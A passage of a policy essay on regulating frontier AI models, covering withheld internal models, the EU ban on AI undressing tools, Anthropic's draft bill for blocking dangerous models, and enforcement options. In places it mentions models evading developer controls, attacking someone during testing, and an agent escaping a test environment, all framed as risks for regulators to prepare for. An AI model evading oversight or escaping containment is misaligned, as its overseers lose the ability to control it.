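People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

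A ban on public access wouldn't stop any of this internal work, and could even encourage more of it. If regulators step in only when a model is released, a company can avoid them by keeping the model internal, where its staff can still use it to write software and develop the next one. Withholding a model does protect the public from some misuse, because criminals can't sign up for it, but it doesn't prevent the model from attacking someone during a test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

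Outsiders know about these models mainly because employees have talked about them. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches. This channel may become the office's best source of information on internal models, but tips are of limited use if the office has no clear power to act on them.

### How a scandal became a ban

The EU banned AI undressing tools by the more familiar route of amending a law. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify it, a few weeks before Grok's pictures spread. By March 2026 national governments had agreed their position on the amendments, and the final law added three provisions to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. They took effect on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting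 nudification apps*.

The new provisions target AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The Act allows fines for forbidden practices of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is greater.

Vergnolle doubts that adding rules was the best response. X already had a duty under the DSA to assess and reduce the risks of its service. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce that duty over child abuse images, where illegality is "least in doubt", they will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design. A new prohibition also needs staff to enforce it, and the AI Office has few to spare.

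The case for the ban rests on the fact that the DSA's strictest duties don't cover small sites, which are often offshore. Shultz and colleagues partly agree with Vergnolle, since they think the GDPR already forbids sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, but they add that victims have to get search results removed one web address at a time. A ban lets regulators act against the tool before it has produced a picture of a particular person.

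Vergnolle's argument is stronger for Grok, while Shultz and colleagues' is stronger for the small sites. The ban could still help with a large service, because it should be easier to prove that a product does something forbidden than that a company assessed its risks badly. But regulators will have to decide how many failures turn a general image tool into a forbidden one, and operators abroad may ignore the ban.

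Shultz and colleagues also want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which show a real person's biography next to a link to an undressing tool. They found 22 members of the European Parliament profiled on such sites. Taking down the gateways would make the tools harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded a suitable model could keep using it.

The ban took about eleven months from scandal to rule, which is fast for the EU. It happened because millions of pictures were public and almost nobody defended them. Lawmakers are less likely to agree so quickly about a break-in that only a few engineers understand. A rule that came eleven months after the first serious accident with a frontier model would also help little if the harm were irreversible.

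### Who should be able to stop a model?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a frontier model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

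Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026).

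| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Could it reach internal use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A national security concern; it published no evidence in June 2026 | Yes, for foreign staff | Used in June 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate | Disputed | In force, apparently unused |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge | An imminent catastrophic risk | Perhaps, because it covers a model's "release or use" | Draft |

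Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and says it would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The June order supports this. The Commerce Department took the models offline, without going to court, over a jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws and would hardly have met the draft's test.

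Anthropic would presumably call that the purpose of the test. After the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A judge would force officials to produce their evidence, and companies would know the rules in advance. The draft would also override some state laws. After a backlash over safety, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

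The requirement of a court hearing is easier to defend than the word "imminent". Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but making it would still take that person a year. The harm is not imminent on the day of publication, and by the time it is, thousands of people may have copies and a court order to the company would achieve nothing. A test based on how serious and likely the harm is, and whether anyone could still prevent it later, would suit published weights much better.

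A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Jordan Mills reports. Judges are unlikely to have the expertise to evaluate a model, but a permanent board could develop it. A single violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million, but the company might treat that as a business expense.

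### Enforce, rebuild or rehearse?

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. The best argument for that view is that the Commission could evaluate a released model now, whereas it might have to wait years to enforce a new law. It could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years after the Act became law in 2024. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the powers are sufficient, but he wants the AI Office to have the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Another law won't solve the problem if a regulator with 36 evaluators is struggling.

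Supporters of a dedicated regime can reply that stronger enforcement does not extend a law to models it does not cover. They would tie duties to what a model can do, whether or not the company sells it. The events of June also support their case. The American government had no law on dangerous models, so it used an export law, which sorts people by nationality and has little to do with risk. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. OpenAI said that the government's control over access to its own model should not become the long-term default. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for slower development so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. A dedicated regime would matter most in the United States, where these companies are based.

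National bans may be valuable partly as practice. In an emergency, officials need to know whom to call, which power to use, how to word an order and what to demand before they lift it. The Garante learned much of this by acting against ChatGPT in 2023, when the stakes were low. The June order was also instructive, because it named only foreigners but cut off everyone. The 18-day suspension gave companies a chance to discover their dependence on the models before a disaster. Greenberg Traurig afterwards advised companies to find out which of their tools relied on the suspended models and to prepare for similar controls on others.

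But officials have mostly practiced cutting off services rather than evaluating models. The Southeast Asian governments accepted promises about Grok without publishing any tests, and none of the national bans required officials to measure a dangerous capability. A more useful exercise would start with a report that an agent had escaped from a company's test environment. Within hours, the regulator would have to get the records, find out what the agent had reached, and have the company cut off the agent's internet access.

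The Commission should use its existing powers over models already on the European market before asking for more. The argument for new law is much stronger for models that companies don't release, because the Commission's authority over them is uncertain and there is no public access for a national block to cut off.
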